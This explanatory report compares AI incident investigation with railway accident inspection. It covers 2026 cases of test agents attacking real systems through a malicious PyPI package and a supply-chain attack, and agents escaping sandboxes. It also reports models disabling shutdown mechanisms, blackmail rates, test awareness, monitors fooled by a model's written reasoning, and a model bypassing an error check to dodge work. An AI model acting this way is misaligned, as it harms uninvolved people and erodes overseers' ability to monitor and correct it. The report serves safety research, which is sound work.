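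Recent incidents give some support to the optimists, at least for current models. Anthropic has assessed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. Each involved a single copy of the model working on the task it had been given. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the task, and some of the models tried to stop. OpenAI's agents did co-operate, but they were trying to pass a test. These findings are much weaker evidence about future models that can plan for longer and hide more.

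Trial and error is therefore a reasonable way to deal with most AI failures, but not with a permanent loss of control. If Bengio and his colleagues are right, the first clear proof that such a loss can happen could come too late to act on.

### How far can near misses replace accidents?

If we cannot let the worst accident happen, we have to learn from smaller ones. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research body, did this in 2026. In July it was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in a cybersecurity exercise with internet access. The model attempted a supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that other people will install) against real people who had nothing to do with the exercise.

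AISI paused its riskiest security tests after an incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes: tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring of tests, and a review of how staff design the tests. Most testing resumed about two months after the incident. AISI responded faster than railway companies often did to their inspectors.

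OpenAI's staff, by contrast, saw agents breaking the rules in May and June and let the testing continue. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI developers are prone to this because people start to treat a warning sign as normal when no disaster follows it. The paper traces the pattern through the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, and concludes that an organisation can follow every safety procedure and still cause a catastrophe. It argues by analogy from these failures and does not measure how often organisations notice such signs and correct them in time.

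The airline research found that companies learn from near misses when they recognise the danger. AI developers have no shared way of doing this. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI, although mature high-risk industries have such systems. They also point out that nobody has settled how to count incidents. The same model making the same mistake in a thousand places could be one incident or a thousand.

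Near misses are also more informative about some dangers than others. When an agent gets out of a test environment, engineers learn which barrier failed and can repair it, so near misses can largely replace accidents as a way to find weak barriers. Engineers learn little from near misses about deliberate deception, because a model waiting for a chance to act without being caught would try not to cause them, so near misses probably cannot replace accidents as a source of lessons about that danger.

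### Can developers hide incidents?

Developers can miss their own incidents for months, so they could also hide them. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three incidents. The search had overlooked some tests that also had internet access. These included a fourth incident, from January, which staff found in August only because they were collecting transcripts for METR, an outside group, to review.

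Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, finding the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. No railway company could have checked its past operations this way. Farr had to estimate the railways' unreported deaths from death certificates, whereas an AI developer may have a record of nearly everything its agents did.

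But the developer owns that record. The public learns of an incident independently of the developer only if a victim notices, as Hugging Face did, and an agent that misbehaves inside its developer's own systems has no outside victim. Matias and Zhang add that New York's new law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and suggest making reports easier to file. That might help if a company fails to report through carelessness, but not if it wants to keep an incident quiet. This condition will remain unmet until someone outside the company can check the logs.

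### What the logs reveal about causes

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of an incident into three kinds. System factors come from how developers trained and built the agent. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information the agent encountered. Cognitive errors are mistakes in how the agent understood the situation or decided what to do. To tell these apart, an investigator needs the agent's activity logs, documents about the system, access to the system, and details of the tools the agent used.

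In an incident at Anthropic, separate from the one at AISI, Mythos 5 had to find a hidden piece of data on a practice machine. Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open. The model went online and uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that supplies most software written in Python. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. The model then used a password or key leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

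The contextual factor was the open connection. The cognitive error was the model's repeated conclusion that the internet was simulated, despite strong evidence that it was real. Anthropic looked for the system factor in its training data but found no single root cause. It found examples of this biased reasoning during training, but they did not become more common as training went on, so there was no sign that training had directly rewarded such reasoning.

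A model's failure can be hard to trace to any one training decision. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made ChatGPT's GPT-4o model flatter its users. Ezell and colleagues quote OpenAI's explanation that several changes had looked beneficial individually but may have caused the problem in combination. Engineers could test the Tay Bridge's iron lugs one at a time and find them too weak, but they cannot remove and test one part of a model's training in the same way. According to The Decoder, METR suggests retraining models without parts of their data to see what changes, but says a full investigation could take weeks or months.

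### Running the accident again

Investigators of AI incidents do have one great advantage over railway inspectors. Anthropic could return its models to a chosen moment in an incident, change one piece of evidence and see what they did next. Stronger hints that the internet was real made little difference to Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, went ahead much less often when investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

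The most revealing result came when Anthropic reran an incident in which an unreleased research model had broken off its attack after identifying the target as real. In the reruns, the model usually continued the attack, so what had looked like a working safeguard was partly luck. A railway inspector could not learn this about a driver from an interview.

These tests also overturned Anthropic's first explanation. On 30 July the company had said the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models apparently believed they were in a simulation. It later admitted it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

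Even with reruns, the same behaviour can have several explanations. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an article on the Alignment Forum, lists ten alarming cases that turned out to have innocent explanations. In one, models solving maths problems disabled a mechanism that was going to shut them down. They seemed to be protecting themselves, but they were confused about which instruction took priority, and stopped when researchers clarified the order. In another, removing one instruction from the prompt cut a model's rate of blackmail from 86 to 18 per cent.

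The right remedy depends on the explanation. If a model deleted monitoring code by mistake, a simple filter that requires permission for destructive commands may be enough, but if it was trying to escape supervision, it will look for a way round the filter. A capable model that meant harm would probably also choose moments when its actions could pass for mistakes.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) ran into this problem when studying the July incident at AISI. In simulated versions of the test, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for deciding that its targets were not real. It also attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. The paper recommends treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model has written that it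 thinks the situation is simulated.

### When the model suspects a test

An AI model may behave differently if it recognises an inspection, unlike a bridge, which carries an inspector's engine as it carries any other. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) found that in 96 per cent of cases, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

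A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. Anthropic tried to measure how often suspicion affected behaviour by examining the model's internal activity during its own audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of a test appeared to shape a real choice in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three slightly earlier models. But Anthropic did not estimate how the choices changed, so a reader cannot tell whether the audits make Mythos 5.2 look safer than it is.

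Test awareness could also make a model look worse. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* cites research on Google's Gemini models, which sometimes recognised that a test was looking for a particular kind of bad behaviour and then deliberately produced it. Mythos 5 attacked real systems while writing that they were simulated. An inspector therefore cannot correct for test awareness simply by marking down every good result.

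Investigators may also lose some of their best evidence, the reasoning that models write as they work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Written reasoning can also mislead. When Anthropic tested new monitors on its past incidents, the ones that read reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 attack because they too accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. Lindsey's team is working on methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly, but its findings about Mythos 5 so far are only weak evidence.

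### Who investigates, and who can read the results?

METR, Redwood Research and AISI have the expertise to investigate, but their access depends on agreements. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes a METR review based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

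The terms are improving. For its investigation of the four Claude incidents, METR will have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to Anthropic's staff, who may share confidential information. The work will last eight weeks unless both sides agree to extend it. METR had much less freedom at OpenAI. But Anthropic offered these terms voluntarily, and another developer could refuse them.

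AISI belongs to the government, not a developer, which gives it more independence. In the July case, however, it was investigating an incident in its own testing, so it had the same conflict of interest as the Board of Trade had over the Tay Bridge. Matias and Zhang also point out that there are no standards for analysing AI incidents, so two investigators may ask different questions and reach conclusions that nobody can compare.

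Publication is the condition that frontier AI comes closest to meeting. Anthropic has released the whole transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, so a rival can check the evidence. But developers decide which incidents to write up, and the reports that state laws require stay confidential.

### Do remedies last?

After Abbots Ripton, British railways began keeping signals at danger until a train needed to pass. The rule worked for every company and stayed useful for decades because trains and signals changed slowly. AI developers have some remedies like this. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been properly cut off from the internet. Isolation, like interlocking, limits the harm a mistake can do, whatever kind of model is inside.

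But AI models get better at breaking out of the environments meant to contain them, unlike signalmen, who did not get better at defeating interlocking. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's agents found a previously unknown flaw in the software that separated their test environment from the internet. As models improve, engineers will have to keep strengthening the barriers around them.

Remedies that change the model itself are less dependable. In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A model may behave well in situations like those in its training and still misbehave in a new one. Anthropic's checks before release found no behaviour as serious as Mythos 5's, because nobody had tried a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation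 with signs of reality.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides evidence on the other side. In the study, AI agents tried to correct ten known failures, including deception and flattery. Each agent proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on a single chip and improved it. The best methods still worked on tests the agents had not seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

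So some fixes carry over, and developers can find them very quickly. But Chen and colleagues chose failures that public tests could already measure. In the incidents of 2026, the test came only after the failure.

Results for Anthropic's newer models are also mixed. In a re-creation of the security exercise, Mythos 5 took a seriously harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, and another newer model, Claude Opus 5, did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic thinks better training explains the improvement. This is real progress, but 30 per cent is still a higher failure rate than the Board of Trade would have accepted in a railway brake.

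Lessons from an incident also go out of date sooner because developers replace models so quickly. AISI published its study of Mythos 5 on 23 October, about three months after the incident, and by mid-November Anthropic had released two successors. Even the categories that investigators use can become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues note that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a list of AI technologies drawn up before transformers, the design behind today's language models.

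Developers can at least distribute a fix quickly. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can add a filter for every customer at once, whereas the company responsible for the Armagh accident took almost three years to fit the right brakes. Anthropic found that filters it had built for a released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. Like OpenAI, Anthropic had left such filters off during the tests.

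### How much does a clean record prove?

Developers could try to show that a remedy works by testing the model many times without a failure. Suppose a model fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which so long a clean run would happen only one time in twenty:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

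After 1,000 clean trials, all we can say with this confidence is that the model fails less than about once in 333 attempts. To support a rate below one in a million, we need

n ≈ 3 ÷ 0.000001 = 3 million trials

without a single failure. If one trial goes wrong, the number needed rises to about 4.7 million. One in a million is not an extravagant target, since a service handling 100 million tasks a day would still fail about 100 times a day at that rate.

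Three million short questions are easy to run. Long tasks are another matter. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Three million trials of ten hours each would take 10,000 agents working at the same time

3,000,000 × 10 ÷ 10,000 = 3,000 hours,

or 125 days. The developer might have replaced the model by then, and the count would have to start again. Some of the old record might still apply if the new model behaved like the old one, but the developer would need evidence for that. A bridge that has carried trains for twenty years is still the same bridge.

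A new use weakens the record in a similar way, because the trials were of a different use. Anthropic's figures show how much the failure rate depends on the situation. Its first three incidents involved six runs out of about 141,000 transcripts in the July search, or one in 23,500. All four incidents involved seven runs out of 481 million transcripts of every kind, or one in 69 million. In the exercise that re-created the worst incident, Mythos 5 failed four times in five. These figures cover several models, and none of them is a single overall failure rate for Claude.

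The trials also have to be independent. Repeating one easy question three million times tests little more than that question. All four incidents happened in exercises built by the same outside partner, with the same kind of setup error, and a million trials in correctly isolated environments might never have exposed the problem.

Test awareness could weaken the result further. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96 per cent of trials, as AISI found, and that those trials give no evidence about its behaviour in ordinary use. Three million trials would leave 120,000 useful ones, and the upper bound would be 3 ÷ 120,000, or one in 40,000. This is a worst case, since a model may behave the same way whether or not it suspects a test. But developers cannot claim the stronger bound from all three million trials until they measure how much suspicion changes the model's behaviour.

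### Who has to act on a finding?

Developers have acted on some of the 2026 findings voluntarily. Anthropic has strengthened its test environments and now sets conditions for partners that test unreleased models without security filters. Bad publicity gave the company a reason to act, as it had for the Brighton railway after Caterham Junction. The American state laws punish a company for failing to report an incident but not for ignoring its cause, but the European Commission can restrict a model or order its withdrawal.

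In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan object to what they call extraordinary intervention, which restricts people because of harms that have not happened, burdens those who are not directly responsible, and bypasses the normal process of making law. A duty to correct the causes of an investigated incident need not do any of these things. It would respond to something that had happened and fall on the company whose model caused it, and a legislature could pass it in the ordinary way, as Parliament did with the 1889 Act. Their objection applies much more strongly to a ban on releasing models.

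### Models that an inspector cannot reach

No single inspectorate could enforce such a duty everywhere. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone can download these open-weight models and run them privately. The developer cannot see what the copies do, recall them, or force their owners to install a fix. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, open-weight models are only months behind the most capable closed ones.

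*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assessed twenty ways of supervising models while people use them, such as monitoring requests or limiting what an agent can do. The technology for fifteen of them is already in commercial use, but they work only if the organisation running the model co-operates and its users have no more than moderate skill. None was adequate against a highly capable state. Someone who has a model's weights can also retrain it to remove its built-in safeguards, although controls on an outside platform may still work.

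Open weights make one condition easier to meet, because researchers can investigate these models without asking anyone's permission. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a study of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The model was asked to add an automatic error check to some software and save the work, but the software already contained many errors, which blocked the save. In 13 per cent of runs, the model bypassed the check instead of correcting the errors. It did so less often when the researchers reduced the number of errors, which suggested that it was avoiding work rather than misunderstanding the task. They found no sign that it tried to cover this up. Anyone with enough computing power could repeat the experiment.

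Open models trail closed ones by a few months, which could also be useful. If investigators find a dangerous ability in a closed model, they could warn software companies and public services before anyone can download a model that has it.

Foreign developers are a greater problem for AI than they were for railways. A badly signalled line in France could not cause a collision in Kent, but an agent in one country can attack computers in another, as OpenAI's did in Australia. If a government cannot inspect a foreign developer, it can still protect the likely targets. Kapoor and Narayanan want schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies to get the help that large technology companies already have in finding and repairing security weaknesses. Those repairs would protect against attacks from any model, wherever its developer was based.
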